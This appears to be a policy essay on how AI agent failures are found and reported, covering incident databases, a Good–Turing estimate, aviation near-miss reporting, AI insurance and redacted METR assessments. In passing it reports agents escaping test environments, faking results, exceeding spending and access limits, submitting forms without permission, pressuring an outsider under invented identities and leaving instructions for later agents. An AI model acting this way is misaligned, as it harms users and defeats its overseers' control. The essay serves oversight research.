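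That is a useful warning for any company whose agents fill in forms on websites. Its engineers can check whether their instructions only list forbidden actions and so allow everything else. Anthropic withheld some details and the names of the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether two cases had the same cause.

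Some failures take even longer to find. The fourth incident in Anthropic's September assessment dated from January 2026, but the company discovered it only in August because its first search had left out some of the relevant records. It then searched about 481 million records. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the seven runs behind the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. If only incidents that serious count, fewer than one in a million of the first-stage flags were correct. The search was still worthwhile because no person had to read all 9.2 million records.

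### What public incident databases contain

Researchers outside AI companies depend largely on public collections of incident reports. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, accepts reports from the public, and its editors group them into incidents. The OECD builds its collection by using software to find and classify news articles. According to The Decoder, METR has collected 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

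Errors in automated classification can weaken early warning. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) mentions incidents that led to cyber-security breaches. But the monitor classed the item as a hazard, meaning something that could cause harm in future, with the explanation that "no realized harm or incident is described". A researcher who counted only incidents would have missed it.

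A more basic gap is that journalists can't report incidents that companies don't disclose. CNAS warns that even the incidents AI companies identify may not reach the authorities or the public. It quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. A public database can therefore show a sudden rise in agent failures mainly because employees have started to talk about them.

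### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

A collection of incidents can also be used to estimate roughly how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents.

In a hypothetical database, 20 incidents fall into six kinds.

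| Kind of failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Exceeded a spending or access limit | 8 |
| Falsified records | 5 |
| Submitted a form without permission | 3 |
| Escaped from a test environment | 2 |
| Posed as several people to press an outsider | 1 |
| Left instructions for later agents | 1 |

Two kinds of incident appear only once among the 20, so the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 2/20, or 10%. The reasoning is that if each incident were compared with the other 19, those two would be new kinds and the remaining 18 would not. With so few incidents the estimate is rough, and the true chance could easily be 3% or 30%.

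The estimate also depends heavily on how finely the database's editors divide the incidents. If they put the invented people under "falsified records" and the instructions for later agents under "escaped from a test environment", no kind would appear only once and the estimate would fall to zero. If they separated cases by software tool, nine kinds might appear only once and the estimate would rise to 45%. Anthropic counts its September incidents as severe examples of known problems, but another researcher could reasonably call some of them new.

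The editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. Suppose one of the two escapes involved 700 agents, as the attack on Hugging Face did. If the editors count each agent separately, the total becomes 719 and the estimate drops from 10% to about 0.3% without any new evidence.

Good–Turing assumes that the next incident comes from the same mix of failures as the earlier ones. AI developers change that mix whenever they release a more capable model or give agents access to new tools, so the estimated chance of a new kind of failure is probably too low just after a major release. Good–Turing also assumes that an incident's kind doesn't affect its chance of entering the database. Journalists are more likely to report a strange failure than another case of an agent overspending, which raises the share of incidents whose kind has appeared only once and makes the estimate too high. Companies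 lower the estimate when they keep unusual failures private. These errors may partly cancel, but there is no good reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

An insurer or government could get a more trustworthy estimate from one developer's complete logs for a single model, with incidents sorted into fixed categories. Even then, they would learn only how likely the next incident is to be of a new kind, and a 10% chance could mean a 10% chance of a misdirected email or of an attack on a hospital.

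### Near-miss reporting in aviation and AI

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early because of a misunderstanding about what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

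The American aviation regulator and NASA responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. Someone who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. NASA's analysts look for hazards in the reports and send out alerts. One clear report can be enough to get a misleading chart corrected, but because reporting is voluntary, analysts can't calculate how often a hazard occurs from the number of reports.

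The British government's plans for reporting AI near misses, part of its work on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, are much less developed. The Cabinet Office has not yet decided who would have to report, who would receive the reports, or whether people who report mistakes would be protected. These choices could determine whether the system works. Rules written for hospitals and water companies might not cover a developer's private tests, where most of the 2026 incidents happened.

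An AI scheme would need to require companies to search their logs as well as report what they happen to notice. Aviation can rely on pilots' reports because pilots usually know when they have almost crashed, but nobody knew about the false murder tip for 72 days. Reports of AI near misses also go out of date faster. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, while developers may replace a model before an investigation is finished. Reports would stay useful for longer if they named the model and also described the circumstances of the failure, such as an impossible task given to a model with an open internet connection.

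A common severity scale would also help, because a regulator could then require immediate reports of the most serious near misses and a monthly summary of the rest. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, places three of the summer's incidents at level 2 on its own scale for loss of control. It treats monitoring and disclosure standards as open questions.

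### Exclusions, AI cover and late claims

Insurers have begun to resolve silent AI exposure, often by excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover under a business's general liability policy for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for defamation and similar harms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion of almost any use of AI from some professional and management liability policies.

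Other policies cover AI explicitly. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer cover from Lloyd's insurers for losses caused by faulty AI tools. Under such a policy, the insurer assesses the model, then pays if it performs worse than expected. For example, a company might have a claim if its chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Rosanes reports that, according to the broker WTW, policyholders are questioning whether they are covered for losses from generative AI.

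Data on AI claims would be more informative than policy wording, but insurers publish very little of it. Insurance prices are only indirect evidence. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* reports a fourth consecutive year of falling cyber insurance rates. Rates may be falling partly because AI has not yet caused many expensive claims, but competition between insurers also lowers them. Claims data also omit losses at uninsured companies, and Swiss Re reports that the share of customers who buy cyber insurance has not grown.

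Claims take time to reach an insurer even when a policy applies. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812 in February 2024, 15 months later. A loss this small would normally fall below the excess, the amount a policyholder has to pay before its insurer contributes. If a travel company's AI agents overspend by small amounts, the company may pay refunds for months before the total is large enough to claim. The insurer then has to investigate the cause and may argue with the company about the policy's wording, as insurers and policyholders did for more than six years after the NotPetya cyberattack.

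Insurance claims are unlikely to be the first sign of a new failure in frontier AI, because the developer may have withdrawn the model that caused them by the time an insurer has enough claims to see a pattern. Claims data can still help insurers set prices, and it might reveal a failure that affects many small businesses without the staff to investigate.

Insurers can change policy wording much earlier, because they can exclude a risk before paying any claims for it. Verisk's exclusions took effect about six months before the July incidents. But they gave correct warning only of the category of risk, and an insurer may exclude AI simply because it can't estimate the losses.

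Dedicated AI policies are more revealing because the insurer has to define the failures it will pay for. An engineer could use these definitions to learn which failures the insurer considers measurable and likely enough to price. But these are mostly known failures, such as a fall in accuracy. A policy tied to accuracy might not pay if an agent did its job perfectly but broke into another company's systems in the process. Insurers could contribute more by requiring good logs and prompt reports of near misses as a condition of cover, which would give them evidence before anyone had a claim.

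### How much outsiders can see

Developers hold most of the evidence about new failures and decide how much of it to release. METR had unusually good access when it investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed internal data. Even so, the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

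METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

This concern is reasonable for safety as well as for profit, because faster progress at rival companies would leave everyone less time to find and fix failures. But a company could give the same reason for redacting evidence that is merely embarrassing, and readers of the published version couldn't tell the difference. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica notes that its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis. Other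 researchers might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but they can't examine what was redacted.

Private evidence can also change whether a trigger appears to have been reached. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR reached this view using a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. A government official with only the public version would have had much less reason to question the company.

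Access varies by project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that the companies removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. For a March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public risk report. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation before publication. The document that reports the fewest problems therefore may not describe the safest company.

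Companies could allow more scrutiny without publishing their research secrets. A government institute or a second evaluator could read the redacted evidence in confidence and state publicly whether it supports the conclusions. For its cyber-security incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks and to let Anthropic employees share confidential information. It has also published the full record of the Mythos 5 attack, so anyone who doubts that the attack was only a severe case of a known failure can check what the model did at each step.
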